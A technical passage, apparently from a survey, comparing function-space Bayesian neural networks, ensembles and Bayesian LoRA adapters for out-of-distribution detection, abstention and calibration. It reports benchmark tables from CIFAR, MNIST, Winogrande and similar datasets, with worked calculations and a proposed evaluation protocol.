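Function-space methods might partly avoid this problem, because their penalty can allow for several plausible functions without forcing each to make flat predictions. The evidence is thin, though. Cinquin and Bamler report accuracy only on familiar test images. They also rotated images to simulate covariate shift, and GFSVI's uncertainty rose with the angle, as it should, but they don't report how many of the rotated images it classified correctly.

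### How much the context set changes the result

GFSVI's results depended heavily on the context set. Cinquin and Bamler trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on clothing, then did the reverse, using three kinds of context points. The first was a mixture of training images and uniform random noise. The second was images built pixel by pixel, with each pixel taken from the same position in a randomly chosen training image. The third was KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They measured detection accuracy, the share of images that a single threshold on predictive entropy correctly sorts into familiar and unfamiliar.

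| Context points | Digits: test accuracy | Digits: detecting clothing | Clothing: test accuracy | Clothing: detecting digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and noise | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.853 |
| Recombined pixels | 0.989 | 0.868 | 0.908 | 0.867 |
| KMNIST | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.997 |

For the clothing classifier, using KMNIST cut detection errors from about 15% to 0.3% but hardly changed test accuracy, so test accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer any of the three. These detection figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the unfamiliar images.

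The figure of 0.997 is less impressive because KMNIST resembles the test data. Japanese characters and digits are both pale handwritten strokes on a black background, so the clothing classifier had trained on images very like those it was tested on. The digit classifier gives better evidence, since its detection of clothing rose from 0.921 to 0.980 even though the characters don't look like shoes or shirts. Perhaps training on characters that resemble digits makes the network confident only on real digits. That would favour context points that closely resemble the training data without belonging to its classes, though one pair of datasets is limited evidence.

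Random noise probably does poorly because almost every uniformly random image looks like static, so the penalty rarely acts near anything a camera would produce. This is less of a problem with only a few numerical inputs, and Cinquin and Bamler drew 500 points uniformly for their tabular data.

KMNIST also made some results worse. The clothing classifier's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, doubled from 0.020 to 0.042. The functional BNN of Sun and colleagues was less accurate on digits with KMNIST (0.943) than with recombined pixels (0.988), but FSVI's detection accuracy changed little. A context set that works well with one method may therefore help little with another.

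### A procedure for choosing context points

The evidence doesn't support a universal context set, but it does suggest a sensible way to choose one:

1. List the inputs on which the model should defer, and separately those that look different but should still get an answer. A clinic might defer on smudged images and unknown diseases but want answers for clear scans from a new camera.
2. Label some of the inputs that should get an answer, and train on them. In the retinal system described at the start, retraining on scans from the new machine removed most of the errors. As unlabelled context points, the same scans would have pulled the network towards uncertainty.
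3. Collect context points for the cases to defer from several sources, including near misses. For a few numerical inputs, sample uniformly over the range that could occur in use.
4. Inspect the prior before training. Draw functions from it, convert them to class probabilities, and check that they vary widely at the context points. Then check that held-out familiar inputs are closer to the training data, as the kernel measures it, than the context points are. If they aren't, change the length-scale or the measure of similarity.
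5. Keep at least one whole kind of unfamiliar input out of the context set, and use it to compare candidate sets. Keep another for the final test.
6. Compare the result with an ordinary network on familiar inputs and on mild covariate shifts, looking at accuracy as well as uncertainty.

Holding out whole kinds of input matters because a method that works for one kind may not work for another. Li and colleagues found that the feature directions most useful for spotting one set of unfamiliar photographs worsened detection of other sets. A random split of a single source would not reveal this problem, since the held-out images would look like the context points.

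The clearest sign of a bad choice is that the model detects inputs like the context points much better than it detects the kinds held out. A drop in accuracy under mild shifts suggests that the context set overlaps with inputs the model should handle, or that the penalty is too strong. If the results change noticeably with more context points per step, there were too few. In a test with a single input variable, Cinquin and Bamler found that 10 were enough for a smooth kernel, while the rough Matérn-1/2 kernel needed about 100. If uncertainty on a fixed set of unfamiliar inputs keeps falling as the training set grows, the builder should check whether the model has learned to answer them correctly or its posterior has merely shrunk.

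D'Angelo and Henning propose generating inputs on which the model has low uncertainty and comparing them with the training data, a check that needs no OOD data. If a retinal classifier is most certain about images that no ophthalmologist would recognise as an eye, its uncertainty doesn't track the training data, whatever its benchmark score. Searching the space of images is hard, and finding nothing strange proves little, but even one confident prediction on a meaningless image is a reason to revisit the prior or the context points.

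## Comparing the signal with weight-space methods and ensembles

Choosing a prior and collecting context points is worthwhile only if the resulting signal is better than what simpler methods provide. An ordinary network already provides an entropy score, and a deep ensemble needs no kernel or extra images. The main head-to-head comparisons, from 2022 to 2024, use small images and networks that were modest even then. In them, function-space methods show large gains in some kinds of OOD detection but little improvement in abstention on familiar inputs.

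### FSVI against its rivals

Rudner and colleagues compared FSVI with many other methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested whether its uncertainty could separate new CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They also trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST clothing and tested it against MNIST digits and NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces). All methods in each comparison used the same architecture, and the scores are averages over ten random seeds.

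FSVI used one of two kinds of context points. The first was monochrome images, each a single colour with values drawn from pixels in the training data, so they required no outside images. The second was images from a related dataset, CIFAR-100 for the photographs and KMNIST characters for the clothing. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Method | Photographs vs house numbers | Clothing vs digits | Clothing vs letters |
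|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.65 | 87.00 | 74.85 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 92.14 | 93.10 | 88.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.44 | 88.46 | 80.02 |
| DUQ | 92.70 | 95.50 | 94.60 |
| FSVI, monochrome context | 94.76 | 96.23 | 95.02 |
| FSVI, related images as context | 98.07 | 99.80 | 97.26 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.04 | 89.22 | 83.17 |
| Ensemble of FSVI networks, monochrome context | 99.19 | 97.85 | 96.95 |

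Mean-field variational inference is a weight-space method that treats the weights as independent Gaussians. DUQ uses a single network to score an image by how far its features lie from learned class centres.

On the photographs, FSVI with monochrome context scored only 0.11 points higher than the ordinary network, well within the standard errors of 0.24 and 0.27. Adding CIFAR-100 brought it level with the deep ensemble, which did not use those images. A builder without related images would therefore have done better with the ensemble.

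In the clothing results, by contrast, FSVI beat the ensemble by 12 points on letters, even with monochrome context. Monochrome images may be a better stand-in for letters on plain backgrounds than for street photographs, though the experiment doesn't test this. The ensemble was also a weak baseline here. DUQ scored 94.60 with a standard error of 1.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from FSVI with monochrome context, and mean-field variational inference beat the ensemble too. Yet both of these methods did worse than the ordinary network on the photographs, so a ranking from one pair of datasets is evidently a poor guide to the ranking on another.

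The fairest comparison in the table is between the two ensembles, since neither used outside images. The FSVI ensemble scored higher than the other on all three tests, by about 1 point on the photographs and 14 on the letters. It also took far more compute to train.

A toy problem helps explain how an ensemble can do worse than FSVI. Rudner and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. An ensemble of ordinary networks was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, because its members extrapolated similarly everywhere else. FSVI, with context points spread over the whole region, was also uncertain far from both crescents.

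An AUROC of 98% still leaves room for many misses. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and a share $m$ of unfamiliar ones. Each accepted unfamiliar image scores higher than at most 95% of the familiar images, so AUROC is at most $1 - 0.05m$. Rearranging gives

$$m \le \frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{0.05}$$

An AUROC of 0.9807 is therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%, and an AUROC of 0.9919 with a miss rate as high as 16%. The ordinary network's 0.9465 is compatible with any miss rate. The true miss rates are probably much lower, but AUROC alone can't establish that.

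### Better detection without better abstention

In the FS-EB experiments, Rudner and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 as context for the function-space methods. On the same networks, they measured detection by the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and abstention by the area under the selective accuracy curve. This area is the accuracy on the images the model keeps, averaged over all levels of coverage. The single-network figures are averages over five seeds, and all figures are percentages.

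| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | Area under selective accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.9 | 93.0 | 99.3 |
| FS-EB | 95.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| FSVI | 92.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 96.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Ensemble of FS-EB networks | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

FS-EB raised AUROC by 6.4 points but the selective area by only 0.1. FSVI detected house numbers almost as well as FS-EB, yet its selective area was clearly worse than the ordinary network's.

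The selective area depends on accuracy as well as on the uncertainty score, so some of these differences may have nothing to do with uncertainty. A classifier with accuracy $a$ that ranked all its errors as most uncertain would make no mistakes until coverage reached $a$. At a higher coverage $c$, its accuracy would be $a/c$. The largest possible area is then

$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a - a\ln a$$

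A random ranking gives an area of about $a$. For the ordinary network, the range from a random to a perfect ranking is 94.9 to 99.87, and its score of 99.3 is about 89% of the way up. FS-EB is about 90% of the way up its own range, a difference that rounding could explain. FSVI made more mistakes and also ranked them less well, reaching only about 75% of the way up its range.

A training method can improve OOD detection without improving abstention on familiar images. Detection requires unfamiliar images to have higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones, while abstention requires wrong answers on familiar images to score higher than right ones. Suppose five familiar images have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the model is wrong only about the one that scores 0.2. Two unfamiliar images score 0.25 and 0.45, so AUROC is 0.6. If a new training method raises only those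 two scores to 0.9, AUROC becomes 1, but the model still has to defer four of the five familiar images to catch its one mistake.

The better detection helps more when unfamiliar inputs are common. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If 100 out of 10,000 images belong to new classes, it makes 595 mistakes, and rejecting every new-class image prevents about a sixth of the mistakes. If 2,000 belong to new classes, it makes 2,400 mistakes, and rejecting those images prevents five sixths.

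The gap between the two measures was even more striking with less training data. The context set remained CIFAR-100.

| Share of CIFAR-10 training data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, FS-EB | Selective area, ordinary | Selective area, FS-EB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.2 | 95.9 | 89.9 | 93.2 |
| 25% | 74.8 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 100% | 93.0 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

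With a quarter of the data, FS-EB improved detection by almost 25 points and abstention by 0.1 points. With a tenth of the data, abstention improved by 3.3 points, but accuracy also rose from 72.7% to 78.3%. By the calculation above, the higher accuracy accounts for roughly 2.6 of the 3.3 points.

FS-EB helped abstention in some cases. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it raised the selective area on photographs of diseased cassava leaves from 95.6 to 96.5. Accuracy stayed at 86.5%, so the improvement must have come from a better ranking of errors. The gain was 0.1 points for melanoma and 0.5 for retinal photographs, and the paper reports no margins of error for any of the three.

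Pretraining also narrowed the gap in detection. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached a detection AUROC of 96.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 98.9 with FS-EB. The selective area was 99.6 for both, but FS-EB still cut the calibration error from 3.2% to 1.3%. That matters for Chow's rule, which needs the error probability itself and not only a good ranking.

Ensembling helped ordinary networks more than it helped FS-EB. Rudner and colleagues suspect that FS-EB's more informative prior makes the ensemble members less diverse. If so, a function-space prior and an ensemble are partly substitutes, at least for this method. The FSVI results suggest otherwise, since an ensemble of FSVI networks with monochrome context detected house numbers much better than a single one did.

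### Covariate shift

Outlier exposure reduced the accuracy of Li and colleagues' network by more than 10% under covariate shift. Function-space training caused no such loss in the FSVI experiments. On CIFAR-10 images with mild corruptions, such as noise and blur, FSVI with CIFAR-100 context and the deep ensemble both got 81.2% right, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary network. The two studies used different outliers and corruption severities, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the function-space prior. On digits rotated by increasing angles, FSVI had the highest uncertainty of the four models compared, and its predictions deteriorated the least.

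FS-EB's results were more mixed. Its accuracy on corrupted images was similar to the ordinary network's, and its selective accuracy was better for several kinds of blur and noise. But it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers collected to resemble the original. Its accuracy there was 86.8%, compared with 88.0% for the ordinary network, and its selective area was 97.2, compared with 97.5. Relative to the best possible ranking at each accuracy, the two models ranked their predictions almost equally well, so FS-EB's lower selective area came from its extra mistakes. FS-EB was still better calibrated, with an average error of 4.0% compared with 7.6%.

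CIFAR-10.1 is probably closer than images of house numbers to what a deployed system usually receives. For example, a clinic that replaces a camera will mostly see the same diseases in slightly different images. These results give little reason to expect FS-EB to let fewer wrong answers through after that kind of change.

### Methods with a GP prior

FSVI and FS-EB don't let a builder choose an arbitrary GP prior, so their results can't show whether such a prior helps. Cinquin and Bamler also compared GFSVI with other methods in the digit and clothing tests described earlier. All networks had three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

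| Method | Digit classifier, detecting clothing | Clothing classifier, detecting digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 92.8 | 80.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| Functional BNN, random context | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| Functional BNN, KMNIST context | 89.1 | 97.5 |
| FSVI, random context | 88.7 | 80.2 |
| FSVI, KMNIST context | 89.3 | 77.9 |
| GFSVI, random context | 92.1 | 85.3 |
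| GFSVI, KMNIST context | 98.0 | 99.7 |

With random context, GFSVI was no better than mean-field variational inference on digits and a few points better on clothing. It clearly beat every weight-space method on both tasks only with KMNIST context. Results for FSP-Laplace were similar in a nearly identical test. With KMNIST context, it reached 97.7% for the digit classifier and 99.4% for the clothing classifier. With random context, it reached 89.5% and 79.7%, about the same as a standard Laplace approximation (90.7% and 80.1%). A GP prior on its own therefore did little for these image classifiers. Neither test included a deep ensemble.

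The FSVI rows are hard to reconcile with the method's original results. KMNIST context gave FSVI an AUROC of 99.8% for detecting digits in the original experiments, but in Cinquin and Bamler's version it lowered detection accuracy from 80.2% to 77.9%. The use of different measures can't explain this. Let $J$ be the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of unfamiliar images above the threshold and the share of familiar ones above it. Then

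$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + J - \frac{J^2}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.998 requires $J$ to be at least 0.937, so some threshold must classify at least 93.7% of each group correctly, far more than 77.9%. The gap probably comes from the architecture, the tuning or the code, which Cinquin and Bamler wrote from the description in the FSVI paper. A builder who also writes the code from that description can't count on reaching the published score.

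On tabular data, context points can cover the input range more easily. Cinquin and Bamler tested whether methods could detect unfamiliar inputs on 11 regression datasets, drawing those inputs from a dataset about songs and matching the number of features. GFSVI had the best average rank among the six neural methods, at 1.5, followed by FSVI at 1.9. Mean-field variational inference and the Laplace approximation both averaged 2.9. But GFSVI's detection accuracy ranged from 100% down to 52.1% across datasets. The low end is hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, since there were equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

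Exact GPs were feasible only for the five smallest datasets. They detected song data better than GFSVI on four of these and equally well on the fifth. On a dataset about concrete, the GP reached 93.3% and GFSVI 65.6%. GFSVI's network evidently lost some of the prior's uncertainty, as the earlier one-weight examples would suggest. But it usually predicted better, assigning a higher probability to held-out answers on four of the five datasets.

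Even that advantage can disappear when the kernel comes from physics. Cinquin and Bamler modelled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 measurements by drifting buoys, using a prior built from known properties of fluids. The mean squared error was 0.021 for GFSVI, 0.034 for FSVI and 0.013 for the GP. This supports the claim that an informative function-space prior can beat a prior on weights, but a problem this small didn't need a neural network.

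### Why the comparisons favour function-space methods

The largest gains came from methods trained with extra images. FS-EB and the best versions of FSVI used CIFAR-100 images in training, while the methods they were compared with used only CIFAR-10. Since FS-EB's penalty is so close to outlier exposure, the natural comparison is with an ordinary network trained to be uncertain on the same CIFAR-100 images, but none of the tables above includes one.

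Using CIFAR-100 as context also rules it out as a harder test. Its photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but mostly show other classes, so researchers often use it to test detection of new classes that look like familiar ones. House numbers are much easier to tell apart from animals and vehicles. In the FS-EB experiments, corrupted copies of the training images worked even better as context than CIFAR-100, raising AUROC against house numbers to 99.9%. Uncorrupted training images gave only 92.1%, slightly below the ordinary network. The 99.9% result is good news for a builder with no outside data, but it also suggests the test is too easy to distinguish between good methods.

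The FS-EB paper is also inconsistent about which unfamiliar images it used in its clothing test, where AUROC rose from 94.9% to 99.9%. Its table lists MNIST digits, but the main text lists KMNIST. If the text is right, the test images came from the same dataset as the context points.

Training times differed widely. One pass through CIFAR-10 took about 21 seconds for an ordinary network, 61 for FS-EB and 189 for FSVI. With the same number of passes, a builder could train nine ordinary networks in the time needed for one FSVI network, or about three in the time needed for one FS-EB network. FS-EB makes up some of this time in use, because it needs only one run per image, while an ensemble of three networks needs three.

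The baselines also varied. An ensemble of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 scored 98.04 against house numbers in the FSVI paper and 95.7 in the FS-EB paper. Different training settings or numbers of members could explain the difference. FSVI with CIFAR-100 context ties with the higher ensemble score and comfortably beats the lower one.

### A fairer protocol

A builder who wants to settle the matter for a particular system could run the comparison as follows:

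1. Choose one set of auxiliary images and give it to every method. Function-space methods use it as context, while ordinary networks and ensemble members use it for outlier exposure. Then repeat the comparison without auxiliary images.
2. Fix a budget for training time and another for prediction time. If the training budget covers one FSVI network, the rival is an ensemble of about nine ordinary networks, or fewer if the prediction budget can't cover nine passes.
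3. Give every method the same number of tuning trials and the same selection rule. If one method may use a sample of unfamiliar inputs for tuning, all of them may.
4. Create a hard test by leaving some classes out of training. For CIFAR-10, this could mean training on eight classes and testing on the other two. Remove anything resembling those two from the auxiliary images.
5. Add a test with very different inputs, one with new images of the familiar classes, and one with corruptions. None of them should come from the same source as the auxiliary images, and the corruptions should differ from any used to make context points.
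6. Set each threshold on familiar validation data alone. Report the miss rate on new classes, and the selective risk at a fixed coverage on a mixture of inputs like the one expected in use.
7. Repeat everything over several seeds and report accuracy for each group of inputs.

The first and fourth steps are the most likely to change the published rankings. If outlier exposure matches FS-EB when both use the same images, the benefit comes from the images and the prior is an optional refinement. If FS-EB still does better on the classes left out of training, its kernel probably adds something that outlier exposure lacks.

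### Which method suits which shift

For new classes that look very different from the training data, the evidence favours a function-space method with related or corrupted images as context. FS-EB is sensible to try first because it takes less compute to train than FSVI and needs only one pass per prediction. Outlier exposure might do equally well, so it is worth testing in the same trial. Without useful context images, the choice depends on the data. A deep ensemble did better than a single FSVI network on colour photographs but much worse on images of clothing.

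These experiments provide almost no evidence that function-space methods have an advantage on new classes that resemble the training classes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, even the best additional OOD score barely helped with images from such classes. A builder should assume that a function-space method will miss many of these images until a test on held-out classes shows otherwise.

Under mild covariate shift, most answers are still right, so accuracy matters more than detecting the shift. A deep ensemble is a reasonable default. FSVI matched its accuracy on corrupted images but took about nine times as long to train per network, and FS-EB lost a little accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The ordinary ensemble also had the best selective area on familiar images, so it is the better choice for catching ordinary mistakes.

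An exact Gaussian process was the best detector on small tables of numbers. It could be used to decide when to defer even if a neural network makes the predictions, though that combination would need to be tested separately.

Many deployed systems will face both ordinary mistakes and new classes. An ensemble of FS-EB networks did well on both in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Its AUROC was 3.4 points higher than an ordinary ensemble's, and its selective area was only 0.1 lower. But its calibration error was 3.0%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary ensemble, so a builder would have to recalibrate its probabilities before using them in Chow's rule.

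## Getting the signal from large pretrained models

The largest network in these comparisons, the ResNet-50 in the FS-EB experiments, has about 25 million weights, whereas large language models have billions. No published work appears to use a function-space prior on a model with more than a billion weights. Weight-space methods have scaled to models with 30 billion weights, but only by confining the uncertainty to a small set of added weights. Most of the evidence about these methods concerns calibration, with little on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

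### Uncertainty in the last layer or in an adapter

The simplest shortcut keeps every layer fixed except the last. The fixed layers turn an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights, with covariance $\Sigma$, then gives each logit a variance of $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$. If $\Sigma$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$, an input with features $(2, 0)$ gets a variance of 0.04, and one with features $(0, 2)$ gets 4. As with an ensemble built on one frozen network, a strange input gets high uncertainty only if the fixed layers give it unusual features.

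Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reaches deeper into the model. As *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it leaves a layer's pretrained weights $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters to train, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. Bayesian LoRA methods put a posterior over the adapter only. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares four of them.

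Laplace-LoRA applies the linearised Laplace approximation to an adapter that somebody has trained in the ordinary way, with weights $\theta^*$. The logits are then approximately

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(x; \theta^*),\ J(x)\,(F + \lambda I)^{-1} J(x)^\top\big)$$

where $F$ is the curvature from the fine-tuning data and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior. Suppose the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 3, which on its own means a probability of 0.95. If that difference has a variance of 4, the average probability is about 0.87, and with a variance of 25 it is about 0.71. Drawing samples from this Gaussian takes no further passes through the model, but computing $J$ takes extra work.

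BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead. It gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a variance, trains both with the ELBO, and leaves $B$ as ordinary numbers. ScalaBL puts a vector $s$ of $r$ random numbers between $B$ and $A$, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. In the layer above, ScalaBL needs 8 variances, compared with 32,768 for BLoB.

With fewer random numbers, an adapter's posterior can produce zero output variance along entire input directions. Suppose a rank-one adapter has $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = 1$, and each random number has a variance of 0.04. When the layer receives $(2, 0)$, both methods produce an output variance of 0.16. When it receives the unusual input $(0, 10)$, BLoB's variance is 4 but ScalaBL's is zero, because $A$ maps that input to zero whatever the value of $s$. Other layers of a real model may supply the missing variance.

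Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to a trained adapter. It spreads the noise evenly over the directions in which the adapter can change the layer, then searches for the highest noise level that keeps the loss on familiar data within a small tolerance, 0.3% in the Gym's experiments. How uncertain the model becomes on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how much noise can be added before the loss on familiar data exceeds that tolerance.

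The priors in Laplace-LoRA and BLoB are centred on no change to the pretrained weights, so they favour the pretrained model's answer where the fine-tuning data are uninformative. FS-EB's prior favours equal logits there, which seems a safer default for deferral if the pretrained model may be confidently wrong.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a GP at this scale. It generates each adapter matrix from a small random matrix of inducing weights, a construction taken from sparse GPs. Like FiD-GP, it is still a weight-space method. The largest model it was tested on has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. On mathematics problems, that model's calibration error was 6.3% with Bayesian-LoRA, compared with 9.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.1% with Laplace-LoRA. Accuracy hardly changed.

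The same paper shows that a last-layer posterior may improve calibration very little. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on elementary science questions and tested it on exam questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. The average calibration error across the four subjects was 35.5% for ordinary LoRA, 34.3% with a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, 17.2% with Laplace-LoRA and 15.2% with their own method. Temperature scaling, which only divides all the logits by one number chosen on labelled validation data, achieved 18.2%. With a temperature of 2, for example, logits of 4 and 0 give the first option a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98.

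*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) adds that neither Laplace-LoRA nor BLoB improves accuracy much over ordinary LoRA, and that both trade off accuracy against calibration.

Nobody seems to have tried a function-space prior here, and the computing requirements alone don't explain why. FS-EB would need one extra batch of context inputs per step. The 7-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used has about 4.5 million adapter weights, so FSP-Laplace with 100 directions would store about 450 million numbers, or 1.8 gigabytes. It is less clear which texts should serve as context points, or how much of a GP prior a rank-8 adapter could reproduce.

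### Setting an adapter's prior by its effect on the outputs

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, take a step towards function space. They keep a Gaussian prior on the entries of the two adapter matrices but choose its scale $\sigma$ by working out what it implies for the outputs. With rank $K$, each entry of the weight update has variance $\theta = K\sigma^4$. Before any fine-tuning, the outputs then vary approximately as

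$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx \theta\,\|g(x)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[f(x), f(x')] \approx \theta\, g(x)^\top g(x')$$

where $g(x)$ is the sensitivity of the output to the adapted weights. Rank and scale matter only through $\theta$. A prior of rank 4 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and one of rank 16 with $\sigma = 0.354$ both have $\theta = 0.25$, so they imply the same spread.

The method estimates $\theta$ as follows:

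1. Run the pretrained model on the fine-tuning examples, and record each residual $r_n$ (the label minus the predicted probability) and each sensitivity $g_n$.
2. For every pair of different examples, compute $r_n r_m$ and $g_n^\top g_m$. On average, the first should be $\theta$ times the second.
3. Choose the $\theta$ that fits all the pairs best by least squares.

Suppose the pretrained model gives each of two reviews a 0.5 probability of being positive, both are positive, and $g_1^\top g_2 = 4$. The product of the residuals is 0.25, and dividing it by 4 gives an estimate of $\theta = 0.0625$. One pair is weak evidence, because two independent labels would also agree half the time, but the noise averages out over many pairs. If the overall estimate is zero or negative, the method uses the tightest prior it allows. The calculation takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes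 for fine-tuning.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, using three sentiment tasks and one news-topic classification task. In all 46 runs, it assigned higher probability to the correct test labels than ordinary fine-tuning did. For the sentiment classifiers, mutual information separated reviews from news articles with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. For the news classifier, which had to detect film reviews, AUROC was 0.83 to 0.90.

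These scores are modest for an easy distinction, and an AUROC of 0.8 does not determine the miss rate at 95% acceptance. The comparison also left out the ordinary fine-tuned model, on the grounds that it has no posterior, although its entropy would have been an obvious baseline.

The formulas for the variance and covariance are accurate only when fine-tuning changes the outputs slightly. In a small test network, they were accurate up to a prior variance of about 0.003, which for a probability means typical shifts of about 5 percentage points. At a variance of 0.1, they were off by more than 50%. The builder also controls only one number, $\theta$. Raising it increases the prior variance by the same factor for every input, so the builder can't use it to specify extra uncertainty just for scans from an unknown camera.

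### What the Bayesian Adaptation Gym found

The Gym compares nine methods, none with a function-space prior. They are ordinary LoRA, LoRA with weight decay, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB. Samplawski and colleagues ran them on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that also accept images.

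Earlier papers mostly used question-answering benchmarks on which fine-tuning could improve accuracy only slightly. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8%. When fine-tuning adds so little, a Bayesian adapter is mainly a compute-intensive way to recalibrate a model. On OpenBookQA, another of these benchmarks, the same model's calibration error was 5.6% with ordinary LoRA, 3.3% with either temperature scaling or BLoB, and 2.6% with ScalaBL.

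Winogrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers per question, left more room for improvement and came with training sets of several sizes. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error in per cent.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 26.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.2 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 25.2 | 19.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
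| Laplace-LoRA | 17.7 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 12.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| TFB | 23.1 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 4.1 |

The best and worst methods differ by almost 14 points with 160 examples but by 3.5 with 10,234, as one would expect if the posterior shrinks with more data. At the largest size, ScalaBL was well calibrated but less accurate than ordinary LoRA (82.5% compared with 85.9%).

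Temperature scaling benefited from a large validation set, which a builder with little data wouldn't have. The Gym's set for Winogrande has 30,164 labelled examples, far more than any of these training sets. In the RoBERTa experiments, where only 13 of 64 examples were available for validation, fitting a temperature made calibration worse for every method.

Deferral also depends on how well a model ranks cases by doubt, not only on calibration. With two possible answers, dividing the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, never changes this ranking. Temperature scaling can therefore supply better probabilities for Chow's rule, but at a fixed coverage it defers the same cases as before. The Gym doesn't report selective risk or the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so its results don't establish whether the Bayesian methods rank cases better. The nearest evidence is the Brier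 score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, which depends on both calibration and ranking and is better when lower. With 160 examples, it was 0.390 for BLoB and 0.413 for temperature scaling. With 10,234 examples, the two were practically equal.

A useless model can still have a low calibration error. After training on 640 Winogrande examples, the smallest language model with BLoB was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, but its calibration error was only 1.6% because its confidence closely matched its accuracy. With ordinary LoRA, the model was right 57.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 40.1%.

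The test closest to the retinal example used SLAKE, a set of radiology images with yes-or-no questions. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter image model on clean images, then added random noise to the test images, up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Every method's accuracy fell sharply. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA still had low entropy on the questions it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

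That result is encouraging about confident mistakes, but it covers only wrong answers. A method that assigned the same high uncertainty to every image would do well on this measure, but it wouldn't help a clinic choose which images to review.

The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The model had to match a plotted curve to its formula, and each round added ten labelled examples. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended up assigning higher probability to the correct answers than the non-Bayesian methods did, and ScalaBL did especially well. Part of the gain may come from better calibration on tiny training sets rather than a better choice of examples, because the experiment doesn't separate the two.

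### Why large models may stop disagreeing

Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that the disagreement between ensemble members, which mutual information measures, may fade as models grow. For example, many networks might see a strange scan and each give a disease probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. If the networks were then split into groups and their predictions averaged within each group, the averages would usually differ less than the individual predictions.

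| Networks per group | Standard deviation of group averages | Mutual information between groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

The networks are the same in every row, and so is the disagreement among them. Averaging has moved that disagreement inside the groups, where comparing the group averages can't detect it. The overall prediction stays at 0.5 and its entropy at 1 bit, so a system that refers cases by predictive entropy would still flag the scan.

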